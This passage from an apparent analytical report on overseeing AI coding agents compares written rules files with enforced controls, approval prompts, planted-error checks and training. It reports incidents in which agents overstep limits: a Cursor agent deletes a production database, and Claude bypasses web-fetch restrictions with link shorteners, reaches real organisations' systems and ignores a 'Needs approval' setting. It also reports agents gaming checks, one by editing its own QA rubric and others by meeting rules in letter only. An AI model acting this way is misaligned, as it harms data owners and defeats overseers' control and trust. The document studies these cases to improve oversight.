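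It is unclear from Crane's post whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the request. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software failures, claims that the team had turned such protections off. An approval prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete`, which should worry a reader, but it would have identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A supervisor who thought the agent was cleaning up the test environment might well have approved it.

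Accounts also differ on the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that every Railway token had full powers whatever its purpose. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway had four levels of access and that this token had the broadest, which covers everything in a customer's account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind of token to choose.

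Crane and Railway agree that a token made for a small job could delete production data. Railway's account is more convincing on whether narrower tokens existed, because it describes each level and admits a fault in the company's own design. But Crane still has a point, because Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens as limiting where a token works and doesn't mention limits on what it can do there. A token restricted to the production environment, for managing the domains of live services, might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume. A token restricted to the staging environment would have been safer, but it couldn't have managed the live domains.

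Crane thought of the written rules as protection. He describes Cursor's instructions and his own project rules as two safeguards that failed together, and stresses that PocketOS had combined explicit safety rules with the best model available. This is some evidence that supervisors trust written rules, but he wrote it after the accident, when he was blaming two suppliers, had contacted lawyers, and had good reason to present his precautions as serious.

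Storing the token is the only lapse he traces to a false belief. He wrote that if he had known what it could do, "we would never have stored it". He took less care because he believed the token had technical limits. Nothing in his post suggests that the project rules led him to leave it in a file.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Before the accident, users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but could not undo one made by a program. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases. This protects customers even if the agent ignores every rule and the supervisor approves every prompt, as long as somebody notices the deletion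 in time.

### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action by the company's own model, Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

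At least two of these kinds of action involved limits that software enforced, so the report does not concern written rules alone. A shortened link can hide its destination, much as a script with a harmless name can hide a `psql` command. A supervisor who knew that the page-fetching tool had limits could still have trusted them too much.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Unlike another instruction in the prompts, this control doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it makes the tests less realistic.

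The October report describes what Claude did, but not what the staff running the tests believed. An earlier report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), is more revealing about people. It concerns exercises in which Claude was supposed to attack only simulated targets. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that had built the test environments. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

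Neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal it sooner. This is a better example of misplaced confidence than most of the cases involving written rules, because people relied on a barrier that wasn't there and did not check it thoroughly. They wrote the sentence in the prompt because they already believed the barrier existed.

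### A gate that passed without checking

A control can also mislead people who know that software enforces it. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, a set of automatic checks that a new version of a program must pass before release. The gate checked new versions of a system that looks for particular conditions in stored sensor readings. In one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although it had run only six of its eight consistency checks and neither of its two checks for false alarms.

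The missing checks needed a data store that nobody had set up in the test environment. Each one produced an error, and the gate marked it as unavailable. The gate then counted failures only among the checks that had produced a result. There were no results for false alarms, so the gate found no failures and passed. The builds kept passing for about two weeks.

The repair added a third result to pass and fail, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. It also made the gate compare the number of checks it had run with the number it should have run. The next build failed because only six of the eight checks had run, the same count that had been passing for two weeks. Six of the eleven tests added with the repair failed when run against the old code.

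The case involved no coding agent or written rule, but it matters for any plan to replace written rules with enforced ones. A supervisor could have known exactly which checks blocked a release and still been wrong about what had been checked. The only outward clue was the short running time, which looks like an improvement.

Jeon examines the gate and not the people who relied on it, so it is unknown whether the green builds made the team less careful. The team had little information for judging the builds, since the results didn't show how many checks had run. Even the repaired gate didn't test whether the detectors worked well. Jeon later found one that was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points.

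Jeon knew about this kind of failure but still ran into it. While removing identifying details from the project for publication, Jeon deleted some material from the latest version but left it in an earlier one that was already online. Jeon had built a check to prevent this kind of leak, but it covered only new changes.

### The Nimrod safety case

The same problem occurred in military aviation, with a document that people rather than software were supposed to check. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in 2009.

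Much of the review concerns the aircraft's safety case, a set of documents meant to identify its hazards and show that they had been dealt with. The main reports, written by the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", yet the company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without checking properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

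Haddon-Cave found that the complacency came before the Nimrod safety case. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. The finished document may have reassured others later.

The same could happen with rules files. A manager who thinks coding agents are basically safe may ask for a quick list of prohibitions and leave the approval prompts to a busy junior developer. The project would then have a weak rules file and weak checking, although neither caused the other.

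Haddon-Cave was much better placed to work this out than anyone reading about Lemkin, Yue or Crane. He could question the people involved and compare their answers with internal documents from before the accident. Accounts of the three agent cases rest largely on what the supervisors and suppliers chose to publish within days of the incidents.

### Rules that held leave no reports

Nobody posts that an agent read "never touch the production database" and left the database alone. Published accidents therefore reveal almost nothing about how often written rules fail. The expected number of published cases is roughly

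*n* × *b* × *h* × *r*

where *n* is the number of times a rule stands between an agent and serious harm, *b* the share of those times that the agent breaks it, *h* the share of breaches that do serious damage, and *r* the share of damaging breaches that somebody makes public. Suppose 3% of breaches do serious damage and a tenth of those become public. Three published cases could then mean that agents broke rules 10% of the time on 10,000 occasions, or 0.1% of the time on a million. The rule is a hundred times more reliable in the second case, but the newspapers look the same.

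Incidents are also more likely to become public if they make a good story. An alignment director who loses control of an email agent will attract more attention than an accountant with the same problem. An apology from the agent makes the story more appealing, though it adds little evidence about the cause.

Some accidents stay hidden until somebody looks for them. Anthropic found its three cybersecurity incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Such rates are rarely available because accident counts seldom come with the total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A wider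 scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Benchmarks can also supply a total, but for artificial tasks. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents to overstep, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work.

The selection problem is worse for complacency than for rule-breaking. To find out whether rules make accidents more likely by making people less watchful, researchers would have to compare projects that have rules with projects that don't. The Lemkin, Yue and Crane incidents are well known partly because the agents had been told not to do what they did. A collection of such cases can't show whether rules have this effect, because it includes no projects without rules.

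One deleted database is enough to refute the claim that an agent will always follow an instruction written in capital letters. A single case can also show which control would have prevented the damage, such as separate databases at Replit. But it cannot show how the supervisor would have behaved without the rule. Lemkin might have given the agent even more freedom, or he might have stopped using it after the first fake report.

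Investigators could better judge whether written rules contribute to accidents if they collected accidents regardless of whether the projects had such rules. Suppose 60 of 100 database deletions happened in projects with a written rule against touching production, while only 30 of 100 similar projects without an accident had one. That would be a reason to suspect the rules contributed, although teams might also write such rules because their agents have dangerous access or have already caused a near miss. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could be a starting point, but researchers would also need records from comparable projects without accidents.

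## Showing supervisors which rules are enforced

Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane were each wrong about a technical limit, and found out only after their data was gone. Supervisors can similarly misjudge which written rules are enforced. Coding tools could correct them by showing what software enforces for each rule. Parts of such a display exist, and researchers have tested one fuller system, but most of the idea is still a proposal.

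### What vendors write and what their tools display

OpenAI and Cursor, like Anthropic, describe rules files as guidance in their documentation and rely on other features to enforce limits. Cursor puts this most bluntly in *LLM Safety and Controls*, which divides the company's features into "security controls" and "LLM steering". Rules are in the steering group and are described as "suggestions, not guarantees".

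A developer who reads only the headings could still mistake Cursor's command allowlist for a security boundary. Cursor lists it under security controls, then warns in the same passage that it isn't one. It gives the same warning about `.cursorignore`, a file that lists what the agent shouldn't read. According to Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*, that file can't restrict terminal commands. The agent's file reader might therefore block a password file that a simple shell command would print.

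The word "enforce" is also misleading. Cursor lets administrators "create and enforce" rules for a whole organisation, which means they can make a rule compulsory for team members, but the agent still receives the rule as text.

The tools display less than the documentation explains. In Claude Code, the `/context` command lists the instruction files loaded at the start of a session, and another command looks for outdated or contradictory instructions. These commands are useful because a model can't follow a rule it never received. But a developer who sees CLAUDE.md in the list learns only that the file was loaded. To find out whether a deny rule enforces a particular line, they have to compare the file with the settings by hand.

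Codex comes a little closer to showing which rules are enforced. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that a hook can show a message such as "Checking Bash command" while it runs, so the supervisor can see that some check exists. According to AgentPedia (2026), Codex's code review can also apply rules from AGENTS.md to a proposed change and point the author to the relevant rule. That feedback is a model's judgement, given after the agent has done the work.

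Any display of enforced rules would have to read the settings active on the supervisor's own machine. Codex loads a project's hooks only if the developer has marked the project's configuration as trusted, so a hook can run on one laptop but not another. Anthropic also notes that teammates can override settings the team shares through a project.

Even correct settings may not work as described. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* (2026) warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of configuration, although OpenAI's documentation said developers could restrict this. Status pages can also be wrong. A Cursor user reported in *Disabled Team Rules still loaded into context* that rules the dashboard showed as disabled were still reaching the model.

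### A "Needs approval" setting that didn't always ask

Michael and Roesner (2026) tested whether the permission labels in commercial products match what the products do in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In May and June 2026, they examined five agents, not including Claude Code: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for files), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. If a product let users grant permissions, they gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder, tried the same tasks under each setting, then withdrew the access and tried again.

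The Claude chatbot let users set each action to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The only way they found to stop it was to remove Claude's access to the tool.

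A draft email does little harm, but the mismatch is serious for anyone who relies on the label. A supervisor who chose "Needs approval" and saw no prompt would naturally conclude that Claude had created no drafts.

Cowork was similarly unclear about how long permissions lasted. Its permission notice suggested that access to delete files would end with the task, but when the researchers reopened an old task, it still had that access. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking for approval, although chat mode required approval for the same kind of action. Codex was clearer because its automatic reviewer had a visible setting, which was off by default, though the reviewer applied to every tool in the session or to none.

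Michael and Roesner conclude that the products appear to give users control but actually reduce it. They could observe these closed products only from outside and on a handful of tasks, so they can show that a label was wrong but can't estimate how often this happens. Of the 21 proposed research systems they surveyed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and none had formally verified enforcement code.

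### Marking each rule as enforced or advisory

Yan found that Claude Code's built-in controls match only about 4 to 16% of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, and proposes closing this gap through the interface. A coding tool could show beside each rule whether a control backs it, and mark rules without one as advisory. It could also log each time a rule would have applied, or help the developer turn the rule into a check that a person can review. Yan hasn't built or tested any of these features.

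The labels would be hard to get right automatically. The language model in Yan's study often classified partial matches as full ones. For instance, one project had a rule that the server may read a certain database field but never write to it, and a rule about file paths can't distinguish reading from writing.

People do better with a written guide. Yan's two security practitioners, who used a reference table of Claude Code's controls, agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related. But Yan later found mistakes in the table. One concerned the sandbox's list of allowed web domains, which blocks nothing unless the developer also switches on a stricter setting. None of the mistakes changed a label in the study, but a developer could easily make this one and believe that every website not on the list was blocked.

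The opposite risk is that a team sees "advisory" beside a rule and deletes the rule as useless. Yan cites an earlier result in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. The label should make clear that an advisory rule can still affect the agent's behavior, but that supervisors need to keep checking.

### ZORO, which asks the agent for evidence

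In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that works alongside a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. They first interviewed ten experienced programmers, who generally thought rules files helped but had little idea which rules were working.

The agent first writes a plan, as usual. ZORO finds the plan in the agent's chat log and sends it with the project's rules to a language model, which divides the plan into smaller steps and attaches the relevant rules to each. In the researchers' example, a developer wants to sort employees' log entries into categories, and the agent plans to add a category field to the database. ZORO adds a sub-step for the existing entries and attaches a rule that any change to the database's structure must also update old records.

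The developer then decides how strictly to enforce each rule. Some rules are only reminders. For a strict rule, the agent must submit evidence before it can mark the step complete, and the developer can also require an automated test. If the agent tries to move on early, a command-line program blocks it and lists the rules that still lack evidence. In the example, the agent then has to go back and update the old records. The developer's screen shows a short explanation beside the rule, with the code and the test result.

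Finally, the developer can attach notes to the evidence, for instance that the right rule was applied in the wrong folder. A language model turns the notes into proposed new wording, which the developer accepts, edits or rejects.

ZORO stops the agent from marking a step as complete without evidence, but it doesn't stop the agent from running a command. If the agent broke a rule against touching the production database by emptying a table, ZORO would require evidence only after the data was gone. The agent also learns the whole procedure from an instruction file, so it could ignore the procedure. The supervisor would be able to see that failure, because the step would stay unfinished on the screen.

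The agent supplies the evidence, and in the published instructions it even types in the test result. Letting an agent supply the material used to judge it is risky. *Cursor Agent (Composer/Auto) "Reward Hacked" its own QA rubric to pass evaluation*, a user's forum report, describes a coding agent that could edit the copy of the marking scheme that the reviewing agents relied on. A reply recommended loading the scheme from a fixed earlier version.

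### What the ZORO tests found

Ma and colleagues compared four versions of the system on nine programming tasks, with one session for each combination. The agent was Cline, an open-source tool, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers graded the results and counted a rule as broken if the agent broke it even once.

| Version | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file only | 51% | 64% |
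| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules also attached to the plan | 68% | 61% |
| Evidence also required | 80% | 77% |

The full version did significantly better on rules than each of the others, but the differences in completed features could be due to chance. The full version processed about four times as much text as ordinary agent work does, which makes it considerably more expensive.

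Compliance rose most for rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before a destructive action. It went from 35% to 87% for these rules, and from 59% to 75% for rules about the code itself. This is encouraging because supervisors often can't tell from a diff whether the agent followed a rule about how it should work.

The tests were small, and the researchers wrote both the projects and the rules. The graders also read the chat histories, so they could probably tell which version they were grading.

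Even in the full version, the agent broke a fifth of the rules. Ma and colleagues found that agents often satisfied a rule's wording but not its purpose. One rule required the screen to show changes without the user refreshing the page. The agent wrote code that refreshed the page automatically and counted the rule as satisfied. A display that relied on the agent's evidence could therefore show a broken rule as proven.

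In a separate study, 12 experienced programmers used ZORO with Codex for two tasks each. The share of enforced rules that passed rose from 78% in the first task to 94% in the second. After the first task, participants reworded 13 rules that the agent had applied wrongly, and 12 of them worked in the second task. The evidence also helped with ordinary debugging. When one participant's charts wouldn't load, he traced the fault to a rule that gave the wrong location for a font.

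### Rules that break the build

A team can show that a rule is enforced by making the automated build fail whenever somebody breaks it. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how they keep up with AI-written code. One said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting". He co-authored the paper, so this is better read as a considered position than as an independent finding. Another participant described builds that stop on a violation so that no reviewer has to catch it.

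A broken build interrupts the work, so it doesn't need a status page. This is close to Bainbridge's principle that automatic systems should fail obviously. Stolze and Strässle expect teams to keep the written rule alongside the automated check, because the rule steers the agent and the check catches its mistakes.

The practitioners said they couldn't automate some checks, including those on trade-offs in a system's design and on whether people could maintain the code in future. One described AI-written code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Build checks also miss any action that leaves no trace in the code. Because the study is based on five interviews, it can show that some teams work this way but can't establish how well it protects them.

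### Proof that a guardrail ran

People who use an agent run by another company can't inspect its settings. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give these users cryptographic proof that a particular safety check ran.

The company runs its agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose hardware can vouch for the program inside. The guardrail is public, open-source code, while the agent's own instructions stay secret. When the program loads, the hardware records *m*, a digital fingerprint of the guardrail and its configuration. For each exchange, the program also computes

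*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the user's request, *r* is the agent's response, and Hash produces a short fingerprint that changes if either text changes. The hardware's operator, such as Amazon, signs both fingerprints. The user can then compare *m* with the published guardrail and *d* with the conversation they actually had.

Jin and colleagues tried to cheat the system by altering the guardrail's code (10 times), the signed document (100 times) and the response (100 times). Verification caught every attempt. Running inside the sealed environment made the checks and responses about 25 to 38% slower. The rented computer cost only about 19 cents an hour, though that was roughly 18 times the price of a basic one.

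They warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One guardrail in their tests caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a valid proof would often have accompanied a miss. A dishonest company could also study the public guardrail and find ways around it. Such a proof doesn't rule out honest mistakes either. The release gate that passed without running all its checks could have earned a valid proof every time, because the program ran as written.

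The method solves a smaller problem for developers who run an agent on their own machine. They need to know which actions the guardrail covers, and they usually have no reason to suspect themselves of swapping it.

### Five rules from one file

A table can show details that a single mark leaves out. Suppose the online shop's CLAUDE.md contains the five rules below and today is 5 December. The settings and test dates are invented.

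| Written rule | What enforces it | Last successful test | Not covered | What the supervisor still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch the production database | The machine has a password only for the test database | 1 December: the production server rejected every password on the machine | A production password added later; changes made through the shop's admin website | Keep production passwords and admin logins off the machine |
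| Run `npm publish` only for a release | An approval prompt before any command that begins with `npm publish` | 1 December: the prompt appeared | A script with another name that publishes the program | Refuse unless a release is due |
| Never commit passwords or tokens | A scanner on the team's server rejects the change | 24 November: the scanner rejected a dummy token | Unusual formats; passwords in logs or messages | Read new configuration files in the diff |
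| Use the internet only to download packages | The sandbox blocks every domain except the package registry | 9 October: a request to another site failed | Harmful packages; tools that run outside the sandbox | Check new packages, and repeat the test after updates |
| Never write customers' details to logs | Nothing | None | Everything | Read every change that affects logging |

The first and last lines of the rules file look equally firm. The table shows that the supervisor can stop watching for direct connections to the production database but must read every change to the logging code. The `npm publish` row falls in between because an approval prompt still depends on the supervisor's answer, which a plain "enforced" label would hide.

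If a developer asks the agent to publish the program and the agent declines because of the written rule, the approval prompt hasn't been tested. To test it, the developer can temporarily remove the rule from CLAUDE.md and ask the agent to run the command in a harmless practice project. For the database, the developer can try each password directly, without the agent.

The date matters because controls can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a control has a 2% chance of silently failing in any month, and the team repairs it whenever a test finds the fault. An "enforced" label will then be wrong about 11% of the time if the team tests yearly, and about 1% of the time if it tests monthly. In the earlier cost model, a rule had to stop about 92% of harmful actions before the supervisor should stop inspecting. If a working control stops every harmful action and a broken one stops none,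 a rule labeled "enforced" meets that threshold with monthly tests, at about 99%, but not with yearly tests, at about 89%.

### Could a green mark make people careless?

An accurate "enforced" mark should make supervisors check less for the harm it covers. This is much of its value, because it lets them focus on the rules that nothing enforces. But they may also check less for harms the mark doesn't cover, or trust marks that are wrong.

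The ZORO study gives some reason for concern about complacency. Nine of the 12 participants doubted at first that agents would follow their rules, but became more confident as they watched the rules pass. One normally checked an agent's work in several stages, but turned those checks into rules and left them to ZORO. Another visibly relaxed and said that with such proof "you don't have to look inside the codebase". Some participants stopped demanding evidence for rules that had already passed once. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is not a formal guarantee and that developers who over-trust it risk "false confidence".

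The study had no planted violations and no comparison group. The participants who relaxed may have missed nothing, and some rules they dropped may have been irrelevant to the second task. The study shows that visible evidence increases trust, but not whether it increases trust too much.

The circuit-board experiment suggests how it could. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants relied on a pass from checks they knew were incomplete, so a small "see limits" note beside a green mark may not be enough to prevent this.

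In the headline experiments, labeling true stories as well as false ones made people less likely to assume that unlabeled stories had been verified. A coding tool that labeled only a few of its advisory rules as advisory could likewise make the unlabeled ones look enforced. Giving every rule a status, including "unknown" where nobody has checked, would be safer. This is an inference from research on news headlines, and nobody seems to have tried it with rules files.

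Wrongly marking rules as enforced could be worse than not marking them at all. Suppose a tool marked rules as generously as the language model in Yan's study, so that only 35% of its "enforced" marks were right, and that the wrongly marked controls stopped nothing. In the earlier cost model, a supervisor who trusted the marks would face an expected cost of $65 per action, compared with $31 for continuing to inspect and $45 for inspecting without any rule. The real loss would probably be smaller, because most of the language model's errors involved controls that covered part of the rule.

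The recorded-session experiment outlined earlier could test the objection by comparing no marks, a plain green mark and the full table. The session would need a harmful command that a green mark appears to cover but doesn't. If fewer people caught the command with the plain mark than with no marks, the objection would hold for that design. If the table brought the catch rate back up to the level with no marks, the problem would probably be the plain mark's lack of detail, not the use of a green mark.

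## Keeping supervisors checking

A supervisor may still read the fortieth change to the logging code less carefully than the first, even when a status display shows that nothing enforces the rule against logging customers' details.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gets harder over time, because long use wears down the attention, judgement and technical skill that oversight needs. They sort possible remedies into six classes: adding friction at the moment of decision, changing which decisions reach a person, monitoring how well people check, training, working hours, and roles. A remedy involving roles, for example, is making sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it. Many of these measures, including enforced breaks and planted errors, don't depend on the supervisor's immediate judgement, so they should keep working when the supervisor is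 tired. Mitchell and colleagues don't test their proposals, though, and most available tests come from outside software development.

### Training that includes failures

People seem to check a machine more after seeing it fail than after only being told that it might. In an experiment published in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers recorded how much information each person looked up to verify the recommendations. People who had seen the aid fail during training were less complacent, though the training did not necessarily eliminate complacency.

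Experiencing failures in training may have only a narrow benefit. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also trained 24 people on a simulated plant with a diagnostic aid. Some saw the aid miss faults during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group relied less on the aid's alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully and were no less likely to follow wrong ones.

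A developer who has seen auto mode's reviewing model miss a harmful command may therefore still believe an agent's false claim that it used only the test database. A training session should stage both failures. An hour-long session for a team of eight would cost about $720 at the earlier rate of $90 an hour per person, plus preparation time.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This agrees with what Bahner and colleagues found about wrong diagnoses. The lesson may also fade, since Dissanayake and colleagues saw detection rise after a visible failure, but seemingly only briefly. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skills but takes time the agent was supposed to save.

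### Planted threats in airport baggage

Many airports test their security officers with planted threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scans of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. When an officer presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the officer examines the scan again with the planted image removed. The scheme measures how well officers detect threats. It also makes officers see threats more often, which should help because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

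In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But officers caught planted images more often than real items, so an officer who catches 90% of planted images won't necessarily stop 90% of real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial, which could undermine the scheme.

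Scoring individuals reliably also takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation between officers' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. Reaching 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 planted images per officer when the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the officer, and reaching that took 214 images on average.

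The average score rose over the four years. Officers may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the stored images. The records therefore support using planted threats to measure checking, but they don't show that planting them keeps people attentive. Buser and colleagues also warn that officers who encounter only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted.

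### A planted-error scheme for one team

The same method could work for approval prompts. The harness would occasionally show a made-up prompt in place of the agent's real one, and it would never run the made-up command, whatever the developer answered. It would then disclose that the prompt was made up and show the real one. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers used one such prompt per session.

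The number of plants a team needs depends on how precisely it wants to know its detection rate. For a 95% confidence interval, the number is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *q* × (1 − *q*) / *m*²

where *q* is the true detection rate and *m* the margin of error. The team doesn't know *q* in advance, so it can use 50%, which gives the largest *n*.

Suppose the online shop has eight developers who each see 40 prompts a day, and 2% of the prompts are planted. The team then answers 6.4 planted prompts a day. Suppose also each planted prompt takes a minute, including the explanation afterwards.

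| Margin of error | Plants needed | Working days for the whole team | Working days for one developer alone | Time spent on plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 percentage points | 24 | 4 | 30 | 24 minutes |
| ±10 percentage points | 96 | 15 | 120 | 1.6 hours |
| ±5 percentage points | 384 | 60 | 480 | 6.4 hours |

A margin of ten points is probably enough to decide whether the team has a problem, and reaching it takes three weeks. The team spends 1.6 hours on plants, and writing 96 believable prompts at five minutes each takes another eight hours. If the scheme makes developers spend eight more seconds on each of the 4,800 prompts they see in those weeks, that adds nearly 11 hours. The total is about 20 hours, or roughly 2% of the team's working time, and costs $1,800. More than half of those hours go to the careful reading that the team wanted.

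The team shouldn't use these results to rank its developers. Each developer would have seen only 12 plants, so each score would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. If the airport figure of 214 plants also applied here, it would take more than a year to collect enough results for decisions about individuals.

The plants should cover only harms that software doesn't already block, so that nobody loses points for sensibly ignoring a harm the software would have stopped. The team should also count how many harmless prompts people refuse, because someone who refuses everything will catch every plant.

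Even a well-designed scheme will probably overstate how often developers catch real harm, because people detect common targets more easily than rare ones. If one real prompt in 1,000 is harmful, adding planted prompts makes harmful-looking ones about 20 times as common. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people start working to improve the score. If managers use the scores in performance reviews, developers may learn to recognise planted prompts instead of harmful commands.

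A scheme like this could also help show whether rules files make people check less. The team writes the plants itself, so a rule that changes the agent's behaviour can't distort the result, as it can in usage records. To detect the same fall in checking as the recorded-session experiment described earlier, the team would need about 170 plants before it adds the file and 170 after. That would take about 11 weeks. Several teams would have to add their files at different times so that researchers could separate the file's effect from those of practice and a busy month.

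### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept a machine's answer, for example by having them record their own judgement first. Explanations alone may not be enough, because people can treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content, according to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In their experiment with 199 people, as summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), forcing reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, while explanations did not reduce it. People tended to dislike the versions of forcing that worked best.

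Forcing doesn't work everywhere. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in 373 people's judgements about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If the same is true of developers, forcing would help this group least, even though they need it most.

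In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on work closer to an agent's. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

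The people who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered a changed step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but no forcing group differed significantly from the control group. A badly chosen question may therefore be no better than asking no question. Participants also could not tell which version worked, since they rated the combination as the most helpful.

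Another analysis in the study, which adjusts for differences between participants, appears to contradict the main result. In it, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. It also reverses which tasks were hardest, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they clear this up, the study is weak evidence for any particular question.

Even so, the question about assumptions can be used with coding agents. In a separate set of interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, the participant noticed that the plan relied on information the task hadn't provided. A supervisor could similarly be required to answer "Which database will this script reach?" before approving the script. Unlike "Are you sure?", that question requires the supervisor to open the script or guess.

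### An explanation before each change

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the most relevant trial with an AI coding tool. In the trial, 78 novice programmers in three equal groups worked on a web page where students could enrol in courses. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and the third used it but had to explain the logic of each substantial block of AI-written code before adding it. A second language model graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and kept the code locked until the explanation scored at least 3.

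After the build, Sankaranarayanan took the AI away from everyone and put a bug into each program: courses seemed to be added but vanished when the student reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | Without AI | AI used freely | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 64.6 minutes |
| Program's test score | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
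| Fixed the later bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Having to explain the code added about 16 minutes, or a third, to the building time, and the program's quality was about the same. It also brought the repair rate close to that of people who had written the code themselves. The repair result is directly relevant to Bainbridge's worry about lost skills.

The comparison favours the explanations in one respect, because participants who gave them had in effect practised for the test. On the locked screen, they repeatedly had to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the page keeps, and the later bug was a fault in those updates. The difference might have been much smaller for a bug in something they had never explained.

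The trial also measured whether people could repair code, not whether they noticed a harmful action. Most participants were students. Professionals who already understand such code would probably gain less. But six people who used AI freely also fixed the bug, and they had asked the AI for an explanation about four times on average, compared with 0.4 times among those who failed. Professionals can make a habit of asking for explanations without a locked screen.

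### Warnings that change their appearance

Another approach is to vary how a warning looks so that people keep noticing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research on browser warnings and security dialogues, which found that presentation affected how people responded and that repetition reduced their attention. A harness could move the command to a different part of the prompt or change the colours or wording.

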